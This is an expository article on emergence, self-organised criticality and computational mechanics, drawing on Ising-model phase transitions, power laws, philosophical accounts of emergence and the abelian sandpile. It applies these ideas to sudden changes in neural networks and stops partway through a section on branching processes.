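# Emergence, self-organised criticality and computational mechanics as explanations of sudden change in complex and learning systems

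## Phase transitions, power laws and learning networks

Emergence, self-organised criticality and computational mechanics are three bodies of theory that bear on why large systems of simple parts sometimes change their behaviour abruptly. Emergence is the appearance of properties or laws that are best stated for a whole system rather than for its many parts. Self-organised criticality, which the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues proposed in 1987, is the tendency of a slowly driven system to reach the brink of a transition without outside tuning. Computational mechanics, largely the work of the physicist James Crutchfield, measures the structure in a process by the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible. Researchers have applied all three to artificial neural networks, which can also change abruptly as they train or grow. Much of the vocabulary comes from the physics of phase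 transitions, and the example of a heated magnet can introduce most of it.

### A magnet that loses its magnetisation

As a magnetised piece of iron warms up, its magnetisation weakens, slowly at first and then steeply, and vanishes at about 770 °C. Each iron atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment. Below 770 °C enough alignment remains that the iron can stay magnetised without an outside field, but above that temperature the spins point in all directions and cancel out. Temperature is the control parameter in this example, the quantity that determines which phase the system is in. Magnetisation is the order parameter, which is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other.

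Physicists usually study this change in the Ising model, which keeps almost nothing of the iron. It puts one spin on each site of a grid and allows it two values, $s_i = +1$ or $-1$. The energy of an arrangement is

$$E = -J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle} s_i s_j - H\sum_i s_i ,$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, $J$ is the strength of their coupling and $H$ is an outside magnetic field. At temperature $T$ each arrangement occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Cold grids therefore settle into the few arrangements of low energy, and hot ones wander among the far more numerous disordered arrangements.

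Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model in 1944. Ibarra-García-Padilla, Poveda-Cuevas and Malanche-Flores (2016), in *The Hobbyhorse of Magnetic Systems*, set the exact results beside their own simulations. With no outside field, the magnetisation disappears at $k_BT_c = 2J/\ln(1+\sqrt2) \approx 2.269J$. Below that temperature the magnetisation per spin is

$$m = \left[1-\sinh^{-4}(2J/k_BT)\right]^{1/8}.$$

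The formula gives 0.90 of full magnetisation at 10% below $T_c$, 0.69 at 1% below, 0.52 at 0.1% below, and zero at $T_c$. Magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, though the curve becomes vertical at $T_c$. Such a transition is called continuous, and the value of the control parameter at which it happens is called a critical point.

Two other quantities change even more sharply at $T_c$. The first is the correlation length $\xi$, roughly the distance over which spins still tend to agree. Above $T_c$, the correlation between two spins falls with their distance $r$ as $e^{-r/\xi}$. If $\xi$ is ten sites, spins a hundred sites apart are practically independent. As the temperature nears $T_c$, $\xi$ grows as $|1-T/T_c|^{-\nu}$. In two dimensions $\nu = 1$, so $\xi$ doubles each time the remaining distance to $T_c$ halves. At $T_c$, $\xi$ is infinite and the correlation falls only as $r^{-1/4}$,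 which means that doubling the distance between two spins reduces their correlation by 16 per cent.

Susceptibility, the second quantity, measures how much a small external field changes the magnetisation. It is proportional to the size of the magnetisation's spontaneous fluctuations, so a system that responds strongly to a small field also fluctuates strongly without one. In the two-dimensional model, susceptibility grows as $|1-T/T_c|^{-7/4}$, so moving ten times closer to $T_c$ multiplies it by about 56.

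Forces between neighbouring spins can align spins a million sites apart in two dimensions, but not in a single line. In a line, heat breaks the chain of aligned spins somewhere, and one break cuts off everything beyond it. Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that in two dimensions many cross-linked chains connect any two distant spins, so the alignment survives local breaks.

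Mean-field theory, a shortcut that recurs in the theory of deep networks, replaces the fluctuating neighbours of a spin by their average. This leaves one equation for the magnetisation, $m = \tanh(mT_c/T)$ when there is no outside field. Above $T_c$ the only solution is $m=0$. Below it two more appear, one for each direction of alignment, and both grow from zero as $\sqrt{T_c - T}$. This picture is qualitatively right, but the numbers are wrong. For the square grid, the theory gives $k_BT_c = 4J$ instead of $2.269J$, and a magnetisation exponent of 1/2 instead of the 1/8 in Onsager's solution. It even predicts a transition in the single line of spins, where none occurs. These errors arise because the theory ignores fluctuations, which dominate near a critical point.

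### Jumps, and why finite systems round them off

When water boils at ordinary pressure, by contrast, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature, with no intermediate values. Physicists call such a transition discontinuous, or first-order. The magnet also has a discontinuous transition, with the outside field as its control parameter. Below $T_c$, the equilibrium magnetisation reverses when the field passes through zero and changes direction. The jump in magnetisation shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at $T_c$, so the critical point is where a line of discontinuous transitions ends. Water's boiling line also ends at a critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, beyond which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct.

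Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff explains why using the Ising model, whose equilibrium properties all follow from the logarithm of the sum of $e^{-E/k_BT}$ over every arrangement. On a finite grid this is a finite sum of smooth positive terms, so its logarithm is also smooth and has no kinks or jumps. Only an infinite sum can produce one. Physicists took a while to accept this. Kadanoff repeats a story that the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree whether such a sum could describe a sharp transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put it to a vote.

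In a finite system the change is steep but rounded, and its shape depends on the system's size in a regular way, called finite-size scaling. Ibarra-García-Padilla and colleagues simulated grids from 5 to 100 spins wide. The susceptibility has a finite peak on each grid, and as the grid grows the peak becomes taller and narrower and moves closer to the true $T_c$. In the two-dimensional model, doubling the grid's width should multiply the peak's height by about 3.4 and halve its breadth. By fitting such relations, they estimated a critical temperature of 2.269 ± 0.002, in units of $J/k_B$, even though no finite grid has a critical point. *Monte Carlo based techniques for quantum magnets with long-range interactions* (2024) shows the same drift with size in a quantum magnet of 64 to 724 sites. A single steep curve is therefore poor evidence of a phase transition, whether it comes from a magnet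 or a neural network. Good evidence requires a series of curves that sharpen with size at the predicted rate.

### Power laws

A quantity follows a power law when the frequency of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for some fixed exponent $\alpha$. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts such quantities with those that have a typical size, such as human height. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

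The exponential distribution, in which frequency falls as $e^{-x/x_0}$, does have a typical size, $x_0$. The table shows how much rarer events become under each distribution when their size increases tenfold.

| Increase in size | Power law with $\alpha = 2$ | Exponential with $x_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 100 times rarer | 2.5 times rarer |
| 1 to 10 | 100 times rarer | 8,100 times rarer |
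| 10 to 100 | 100 times rarer | about $10^{39}$ times rarer |

A reader could work out $x_0$ from the exponential column alone, because events much larger than $x_0$ practically never happen, but nothing in the power-law column indicates its value. Newman proves that only power laws lack a characteristic scale in this way. The proof assumes that changing the unit of measurement by any factor $b$ leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, so that $p(bx) = g(b)\,p(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $b$ and then setting $b=1$ gives $x\,p'(x) = -\alpha\,p(x)$ for some constant $\alpha$, and the solution is $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as rare, very large events turn up.

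Critical points produce power laws because the correlation length, which would otherwise set a typical size, becomes infinite. Newman shows this with percolation, a model with no temperature or energy. Each square of a grid is coloured at random with probability $p$, and adjoining coloured squares form clusters. As $p$ increases, the clusters grow until one spans the grid. On an infinite grid, the average cluster size first diverges at $p \approx 0.5927$. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, here by merging small squares into larger ones. Large clusters keep their shape but cover fewer of the new squares, so the redrawn grid looks like one with a smaller average cluster. At the critical point, however, the average is infinite and stays infinite. The distribution of cluster sizes must then look the same at every magnification, which makes it a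 power law. On a finite grid, the power law holds only up to clusters about as large as the grid.

A power law does not by itself show that a system is near a phase transition. When someone strikes typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, the frequency of any particular "word" falls exponentially with its length, while the number of possible words rises exponentially. Together these produce a power law of word frequencies with $\alpha$ close to 2, although nothing in the process is near a transition. Newman thinks that most power laws seen in experiments probably have some source other than phase transitions. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, attribute part of the long dispute over Bak's theory to readers who took every power law, or every burst of activity, as proof of criticality. Even establishing that data follow a power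 law takes careful statistics, since other distributions can look straight on a log-log plot over several powers of ten.

### Universality

Critical exponents depend on few of a system's details. The Ising model also describes a crude fluid if $+1$ means a site with a molecule on it and $-1$ an empty site, with density taking the place of magnetisation. Real molecules do not sit on a grid, but a real fluid near its critical point has the same exponents as the three-dimensional Ising model, and so do magnets whose spins favour one axis. Systems that differ in detail but share their critical exponents form a universality class.

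*Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) collects decades of calculations for this class. The order parameter vanishes as $|1-T/T_c|^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ about 0.326, and $\nu$ is about 0.630. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists measurements of $\beta$, including 0.324 and 0.341 for the liquid–vapour transition and 0.327 for a mixture of two fluids. The 0.341 measurement differs from the calculated value by much more than its error bar of 0.002, but all three are far from the mean-field value of 0.5. More recently, *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) used mathematical consistency conditions to narrow the range of possible exponents, without simulating a magnet or a fluid.

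The correlation length also explains universality. Marković and Gros (2013) write in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* that once this length far exceeds the range of the forces between the parts, collective behaviour no longer depends on microscopic detail. It still depends on factors such as the number of dimensions (in two dimensions, $\beta$ is 1/8) and the symmetry of the order parameter. Universality justifies studying toy models, and it gives some content to the claim that a brain or a network is "critical", because the claim then implies exponents that can be checked.

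### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The input is a list of numbers $x$, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. A layer multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

$$x' = \phi(Wx + b).$$

The output $x'$ is the input to the next layer, and a deep network has many layers. Before training, the weights are random numbers whose variance the designer chooses.

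Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. In gradient descent, a computer works out how the loss $L$ would change with a small change in each weight $w$, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where the learning rate $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. Researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. A network that does well on these has generalised; one that does well only on its training examples may simply have memorised them.

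Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8 per token (in natural logarithms), and a probability of one half for the right token gives 0.69. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Each transformer layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text takes in a weighted mixture of information from itself and earlier positions. The network computes the proportions of that mixture afresh from each text. Ordinary layers then process each position separately.

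Like the magnet, a network has many simple parts. Several quantities could serve as its control parameters, such as the variance of its starting weights, the number of training steps or the number of weights. Its order parameter might be accuracy on unseen examples, or how distinguishable two different inputs remain after a hundred layers. But the magnet is in thermal equilibrium and a network partway through training generally is not, so applying any of the formulas above to networks requires a separate argument.

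### Where the change is

Kadanoff asks whether phase transitions are real, given that they need infinite systems and physical objects are finite. He answers that physicists extrapolate from the behaviour of large bodies and use that extrapolation to imagine a sharp transition. Still, iron won't hold a magnetisation above 770 °C, whatever theory anyone uses to describe it.

A third possibility is that a change looks sudden only because of how it is measured. If the only test of a magnet is whether it can lift a certain nail, the result switches from yes to no at one temperature as the iron warms. With a heavier nail, the result switches at a lower temperature, where the magnetisation is declining gently, so the abruptness comes entirely from the yes-or-no test. Some researchers suspect that certain "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and large ones have, seem to appear suddenly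 for the same reason. So when a magnet, a pile of sand or a neural network seems to change in kind, is the change in the system, in its description or in the measurement?

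## What "emergence" means

Emergence has no agreed definition. Whether a sudden change lies in a system or only in someone's description of it depends partly on what emergence is. Jessica Wilson writes of "a bewildering variety of accounts" in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024). In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau names two ideas behind them: emergent phenomena arise from underlying processes, but are somehow autonomous from those processes. Philosophers disagree mainly about what "autonomous" means. The leading definitions are easiest to compare using a small example with completely explicit rules.

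### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Time advances in steps, and a cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. In every other case the cell is dead at the next step. Five live cells (marked #) in the right arrangement form a glider:

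```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

By step 4 the original shape has reappeared one cell lower and one cell further right. If nothing gets in its way, it travels along that diagonal for ever, although the cells themselves don't move.

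### Mill and Broad

John Stuart Mill was the first of the British philosophers who gave emergence its modern form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* recounts, Mill argued in 1843 that the influences of a living thing's parts do not simply add up. He concluded that organised bodies have further laws, which supplement the basic laws of physics without replacing them. But effects can easily fail to add up without any further laws. In the Game of Life, a dead cell comes to life if it has three live neighbours, but not if it has two or four. The neighbours' effects therefore do not add up even for a single cell, yet the glider needs no law beyond the rule for cells.

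C. D. Broad set a stricter test in 1925, by which a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. He accepted that the parts determine the property. For example, silver and chlorine in the right proportions always make something with the properties of silver chloride. But he thought this connection was a basic law of nature, which chemists could learn only by studying the compound itself.

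The glider fails Broad's test because anyone could work out Life's rule from other patterns and then deduce the glider on paper. Broad's own examples have not held up either. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Jaegwon Kim (1999) calls the choice of chemical and biological properties as examples of emergence an understandable mistake, given the state of science before solid-state physics and molecular biology.

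### Anderson and broken symmetry

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that this does not enable anyone to reconstruct the universe from them. Chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, and molecular biology obeys the laws of chemistry, but each science needs concepts that the one below it lacks.

His argument is about symmetry. A law is symmetric if some change of viewpoint, such as reflection in a mirror, leaves it the same. In quantum mechanics, a state that never changes must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a negative nitrogen atom at the top and three positive hydrogen atoms at the base. Because the pyramid has a negative end and a positive end, the symmetry forbids it from being an unchanging state. The nitrogen tunnels through the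 hydrogens and back, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, and it has no charged ends.

Anderson then considers larger molecules. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must also invert in theory, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars that living things make all spiral the same way and never invert. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end, and although the reverse arrangement has exactly the same energy, a crystal could not reach it unaided within the age of the universe. The laws are the same throughout this series, but the time a system needs to show their symmetry grows until the symmetry no longer matters. Similarly,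 reversing every spin in the Ising model with no outside field leaves the energy unchanged, yet a cold piece of iron stays magnetised in one direction.

Anderson concludes that a large system usually has less symmetry than the laws that govern it, and that this "broken symmetry" becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many parts. To show how hard such behaviour is to foresee, he points out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did. The delay shows how hard it is to find the right concept, but it does not show that superconductivity is undeducible in Broad's sense, since physicists did eventually explain it from those laws.

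The glider only partly illustrates Anderson's idea. Life's rule is the same in all four diagonal directions but a glider travels in just one, so the pattern has less symmetry than the rule. However, the five starting cells are already asymmetric, and making the system larger does not add to that asymmetry.

### Bedau: derivable only by simulation

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system whose large-scale states consist entirely of the states of its parts. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts and the outside conditions (including the starting arrangement), "but only by simulation". Simulation means applying the rule step by step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one predicts.

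Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells. It throws out debris and gliders in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow without limit is to run it. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, and the fact that its growth stops is weakly emergent.

A lone glider, by contrast, is not weakly emergent on this definition. Working through four steps by hand shows that it moves one cell down and one cell right, so after a million steps it will be 250,000 cells lower and 250,000 further right. But whether a random field of live cells will soon produce a glider is usually weakly emergent. In one of the two random starts that Bedau illustrates, a glider was forming by step 26, while in the other none had appeared by step 115. The same property can therefore be emergent in one setting and not in another.

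Bedau intends this as a claim about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the system. Weak emergence is therefore difficult to establish in any particular case, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. Conway showed that suitable arrangements of Life patterns can carry out any computation. Since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, no algorithm can decide for every Life pattern whether it will ever settle down. This proof does not rule out a shortcut for a particular pattern, such as the R pentomino.

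The lack of a shortcut, which Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, may also be too weak a criterion for emergence. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that it guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence.

### Chalmers: surprise and impossibility

David Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence, a distinction now best known from his 2006 chapter. A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. Gliders in the Game of Life are among his examples of weak emergence without strong emergence, because they follow from the game's rules but someone who knew only the rules might well not expect them.

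Chalmers and Bedau thus use "weak emergence" for different things. Bedau defines it by a formal fact about derivations, and a lone glider does not meet his definition. For Chalmers it depends on an observer, and in an earlier note attached to the paper he calls emergence "a psychological property". The same glider that surprises a beginner will not surprise someone who has watched hundreds of them.

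Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. If so, further laws of nature must connect brain states with experiences, much as Broad supposed for chemistry. Many philosophers reject one or both of these arguments.

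In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022), Thomas Schmickl found that simple large-scale models could predict Life's overall behaviour once he had fitted them to simulations, while a model built up from the cell rule failed badly. The simulations use only the cell rule, so the behaviour follows from it and is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, despite the paper's title.

### Could a strongly emergent property cause anything?

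Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, argues that strongly emergent properties would cause nothing that the states they arise from don't already cause. Suppose that pain is such a property, that it arises from a neural state $P$, and that it causes a wish for relief. The wish arises from its own neural state, $P^*$, which guarantees the wish whatever came before. Pain can then cause the wish only by causing $P^*$, which is "downward" causation from the mental level to the neural one. But $P$ guarantees the pain, so if the pain is enough to bring about $P^*$, then $P$ is enough as well, and the pain seems redundant.

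If both were causes, every effect of an emergent property would have two sufficient causes at once, and the emergent property would contribute nothing that its base did not. Pain also cannot be an intermediate step in a causal chain from $P$ to $P^*$, because $P$ does not cause the pain in the way an earlier event causes a later one.

The alternative is that physical law alone would not take the brain from $P$ to $P^*$, and the pain is also needed. A physical event would then lack a sufficient physical cause, which violates the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

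Kim accepts that wholes can be causes. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a second-floor window scatters molecules when it lands, and although no part of the vase weighs a kilogram, its mass is just the sum of the masses of its parts. Kim's argument also doesn't apply to properties that can be defined by what they do. His example is the gene, which is by definition whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to do this, so a gene has the causal powers of the DNA. Similarly, when two gliders collide and annihilate each other, they are not causes in addition to their cells, because a glider is just certain cells in a certain arrangement. Kim doubts that anyone can define the feeling of pain by what it does, so it remains open to his argument.

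Philosophers have replied by rejecting different premises. Those who defend weak emergence usually keep physical closure and deny that a high-level cause needs powers of its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it may be enough that the high-level property makes the difference. If any of a hundred neural states would have given someone a headache and sent them to look for an aspirin, the headache explains the search better than the particular neural state does. This defends high-level explanation well, but it does not show that high-level properties have the new causal powers that strong emergence requires.

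Defenders of strong emergence have to explain where those powers come from. Carl Gillett drops the completeness of physics and argues that the resulting view is coherent. Sydney Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, suggests that particles have "micro-latent" powers, which appear only in certain combinations, and that wholes can then affect later events without any special difficulty. John Symons, in *Emergence and Reflexive Downward*, also appeals to the effect of structure on the powers of the parts. If such latent powers existed, experiments on simple systems would miss them, and predictions for complex systems would be wrong. Physics could therefore be incomplete in the way that Broad thought.

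Kim's argument shows what strong emergence would require, but only evidence can settle whether it occurs, and there is little sign that it does. Chalmers finds downward causation coherent but knows of no compelling example, and thinks the most likely place for it is measurement in quantum mechanics. Bedau complains that defenders of strong emergence keep citing the same decades-old papers on embryonic cells and consciousness. A simulated magnet and an artificial neural network have explicit rules, and a long enough calculation from those rules reproduces whatever they do, so strong emergence is not needed to explain an abrupt change in either of them.

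### A smaller set of variables

Many scientists mean something more practical by emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, treat it as a change in organisation that makes a shorter description possible. At minimum, this requires a coarse-graining that compresses the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour. Physicists call the resulting laws an effective theory. For example, molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every molecule in a liquid, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as pressure.

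*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such a level to software. When a computer runs the command c=a+b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of the transistors that store them. The paper builds on Crutchfield's computational mechanics and is one of several attempts to measure emergence.

The glider passes this test easily. Describing every cell of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only one glider, describing the glider's position, heading and place in its four-step cycle is enough, and takes about 17 bits. The effective theory, that the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, is exact until the glider meets something.

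This idea is compatible with Bedau's definition, although the two seem opposed. An effective theory is a shortcut, and a shortcut disqualifies a property from weak emergence, but Bedau's definition concerns derivations from the rule for the parts, whereas scientists can discover an effective theory by observing the whole. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau gives an example from a variant of Life in which a live cell survives only if it has exactly three live neighbours. Random starts in this variant quickly collapse into a few still or blinking patterns. Bedau learned this law by watching simulations, and only a simulation reveals exactly which patterns remain. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain combines both ideas in one definition, which requires large-scale states to be impossible to derive without simulation and also compressible.

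### Four things that go by one name

People who call something emergent may have any of four properties in mind:

- **Novelty:** the whole has a kind of property that none of its parts has.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can work out what the system will do from its parts and rules without simulating it, or perhaps at all.
- **Abruptness:** the system's behaviour changes greatly within a short time, or after a small change in a control parameter.
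- **Compressibility:** a few variables are enough to predict what a system of many parts will do.

Several of these often occur together. When water boils, for instance, its density changes abruptly, and a few bulk quantities describe it well before and after. But each can occur without the other three.

A hundred pins stuck at random into a board form a shape. The shape is novel, in the sense that no single pin has it, but it is not unpredictable, abrupt or compressible. Anyone with a list of the pins' positions can draw it, moving one pin slightly changes it slightly, and no description much shorter than the list would specify it.

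Another of Bedau's variants of Life shows unpredictability alone. In it, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost every starting pattern grows into a constantly changing, disordered mass. As far as anyone knows, only simulation can determine whether a particular cell in that mass will be alive at step 1,000. Being alive is not a novel property, because any single cell can have it. Nor is there any abruptness, because changing a few of the starting cells leaves the general character of the behaviour the same. And no summary, such as the proportion of live cells, would give the state of that one cell.

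A display board of 10,000 lamps can change suddenly without having any of the other properties. Suppose its operator writes down two random patterns in advance, and at noon the board switches from one to the other. About half the lamps change at once. Each lamp is still either on or off, the operator knows exactly what will happen, and no description much shorter than the operator's list would predict which lamps will be lit.

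A handful of gravel thrown by an astronaut on the Moon shows compressibility alone. Until the first stone lands, six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, are enough to predict the path of the gravel's centre of mass, however the stones tumble. The centre of mass has a position and a velocity, as every stone does, and its motion follows from Newton's laws without a simulation. Few people would call this motion emergent, and Krakauer and colleagues treat compression as necessary but not sufficient for emergence.

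A jump is therefore not sufficient for emergence, since nothing emerges on the lamp board under any of the definitions above. Nor is it necessary, since a glider moves steadily and the equations of fluid dynamics hold for a liquid that never boils or freezes. Krakauer and colleagues state that emergence does not require an abrupt change, although work on language models commonly uses the word to mean one. Evidence that an ability improves gradually would refute the claim that it appeared abruptly, but would not settle whether a new and simpler organisation had formed inside the network.

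## The sandpile model and how it tunes itself

A magnet reaches its critical point only when something holds its temperature at one exact value. Mountain ranges and rivers also show patterns that physicists associate with critical points, although nobody tunes them. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld tried to explain two such patterns together. One was the fractal, a shape such as a coastline or a river network that looks similar at many magnifications. The other was 1/f noise, a fluctuating signal whose power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f$, so that slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Electrical currents, flowing water and prices all show it. According to Watkins and colleagues, the argument in the original papers was that a critical system has no typical length, so its disturbances should have no typical duration either, and a single mechanism could produce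 both patterns.

Bak and his colleagues proposed that a system can reach the critical state without tuning because that state is an attractor, which the system approaches from any starting point. They illustrated this with a pile of sand. As grains fall slowly onto a table, the pile steepens until sand leaves as fast as it arrives. After that, one more grain may move nothing or set off a slide across the whole pile. Their computer model based on this pile became the standard example of self-organised criticality, even though its noise later turned out to follow $1/f^2$ instead of $1/f$.

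### Ten topplings on a small grid

The model runs on a square grid whose sites each hold a whole number of grains. A grain lands on a random site. Any site with more than three grains topples, losing four grains and passing one to each of its four neighbours. At the edge, grains meant for missing neighbours fall off the grid. A toppling can push neighbouring sites above three grains, and they then topple too. An avalanche is all the topplings that one added grain sets off. The next grain lands only when every site holds three grains or fewer.

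Suppose that every site of a 3-by-3 grid holds three grains and one more lands at the centre:

```
grain      centre     edges      corners and
lands      topples    topple     centre topple
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
3 4 3      4 0 4      0 4 0      3 0 3
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
```

The centre topples twice and the other eight sites once each. Each edge site drops one grain off the table and each corner drops two, so 12 of the 28 grains leave and 16 remain. The avalanche has a size of ten (the number of topplings), an area of nine (the number of sites that toppled) and a duration of three rounds.

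In the third grid above, the corners and the centre topple together, but they could also have toppled one at a time. Dhar proves in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models* that the order never matters. An overloaded site stays overloaded until it topples, because topplings elsewhere never remove grains from it. Each toppling adds and subtracts fixed numbers of grains, so two topplings give the same result in either order. Any permitted sequence therefore leads to the same final grid, and, as *The Abelian sandpile* states, each site topples the same number of times. Mathematicians call operations abelian when their order doesn't affect the result, and the model is now usually known as the abelian sandpile.

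This property makes exact results possible. For example, two neighbouring sites can never both become empty, because a site empties only by toppling, which puts a grain on its neighbour. Arrangements with two empty neighbours therefore disappear for good once the pile has run for a while. Dhar shows that the arrangements that keep returning are all equally likely, and gives a formula for their number. On the 3-by-3 grid, 100,352 of the 262,144 arrangements with no overloaded site keep returning.

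Dhar also calculates the average avalanche size without simulation. In the steady state, a site loses as many grains as it gains, on average. It loses four when it topples and gains one when a neighbour topples. Four times its expected number of topplings therefore equals the sum of its neighbours' expected numbers, plus one if the new grain landed there. For a grain that lands at the centre of the 3-by-3 grid, these equations give 3/8 of a toppling at the centre, 1/8 at each edge site and 1/16 at each corner, or 1.125 in all. The earlier avalanche of ten was unusually large. On a grid $L$ sites wide, the average for a randomly placed grain grows as $L^2$, because a grain moves like a random walker before it reaches an edge. The average is about 370 topplings at $L=100$.

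### The distribution of avalanches

An average that grows without limit means that large avalanches cannot be very rare, but it does not by itself imply a power law. As Dhar points out, a great many small avalanches and an occasional enormous one could have the same average. The stronger claim is that avalanche sizes obey finite-size scaling, as the susceptibility of a simulated magnet does. If $P(s,L)$ is the probability of an avalanche of $s$ topplings on a grid of width $L$, the claim is that

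$$P(s,L) = s^{-\tau}\,F\!\left(s/L^{D}\right).$$

The function $F$ is roughly constant for avalanches much smaller than $L^D$ and falls towards zero for larger ones. The exponents $\tau$ and $D$ and the function $F$ are the same for every $L$, so suitably rescaled curves from small and large grids should coincide.

Tebaldi, De Menech and Stella tested this in *Multifractal Scaling in the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Sandpile and Edge Events*, using grids from 128 to 1,024 sites wide and up to 100 million avalanches. If the formula holds, the average of $s^q$ grows as $L^{D(q+1-\tau)}$, so raising $q$ by one always adds $D$ to the exponent. For avalanche areas, the increase is 2.02 or 2.03 at every step, which fits the formula. For toppling counts, it climbs from 2.70 to 2.92, so no single $D$ describes them. Physicists call this multifractal scaling. Rare avalanches that spill over the edge strongly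 influence the result, but the toppling counts for a given area remain multifractal without them.

The irregularity comes from the way smaller events, called waves, combine to form every avalanche. No site topples more than once in a wave. Of the ten topplings above, the first wave contains nine, one at each site, and the second contains only the centre's second toppling. *Scaling of waves in the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile model* finds simple scaling for waves but not for whole avalanches.

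A variant by the physicist S. S. Manna scales much more cleanly than the original model. In it, a site with two or more grains topples by sending two of them to neighbours, each chosen independently at random. *Inhomogeneous sandpile model* reports that the moment test Tebaldi and colleagues applied to the original model shows ordinary finite-size scaling in Manna's, which suggests that the two models belong to different universality classes. *Abelian Manna model on various lattices in one and two dimensions* (2011) contrasts the Manna model's robust scaling with the poor scaling of the original sandpile and of the earthquake and forest-fire models described below.

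Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional version in *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality* and estimated $\tau = 1.10$ and $D = 2.21$. With these values, the formula makes the average avalanche size grow as $L^{D(2-\tau)} = L^{1.99}$, close to the $L^2$ required by the random wandering of grains.

### Avalanches as branching processes

The power law is easiest to derive if avalanches never cross their own path. In a branching process, each active site independently activates others, $\sigma$ of them on average. This number is the branching parameter. One activation leads on average to $\sigma$ in the next generation, $\sigma^2$ in the one after, and so on, so for $\sigma$ below 1 the average avalanche has size

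$$1+\sigma+\sigma^2+\cdots = \frac{1}{1-\sigma}.$$

The average avalanche size is 10 when $\sigma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\sigma = 0.99$. When $\sigma = 1$, the average is infinite, although each avalanche still eventually stops.

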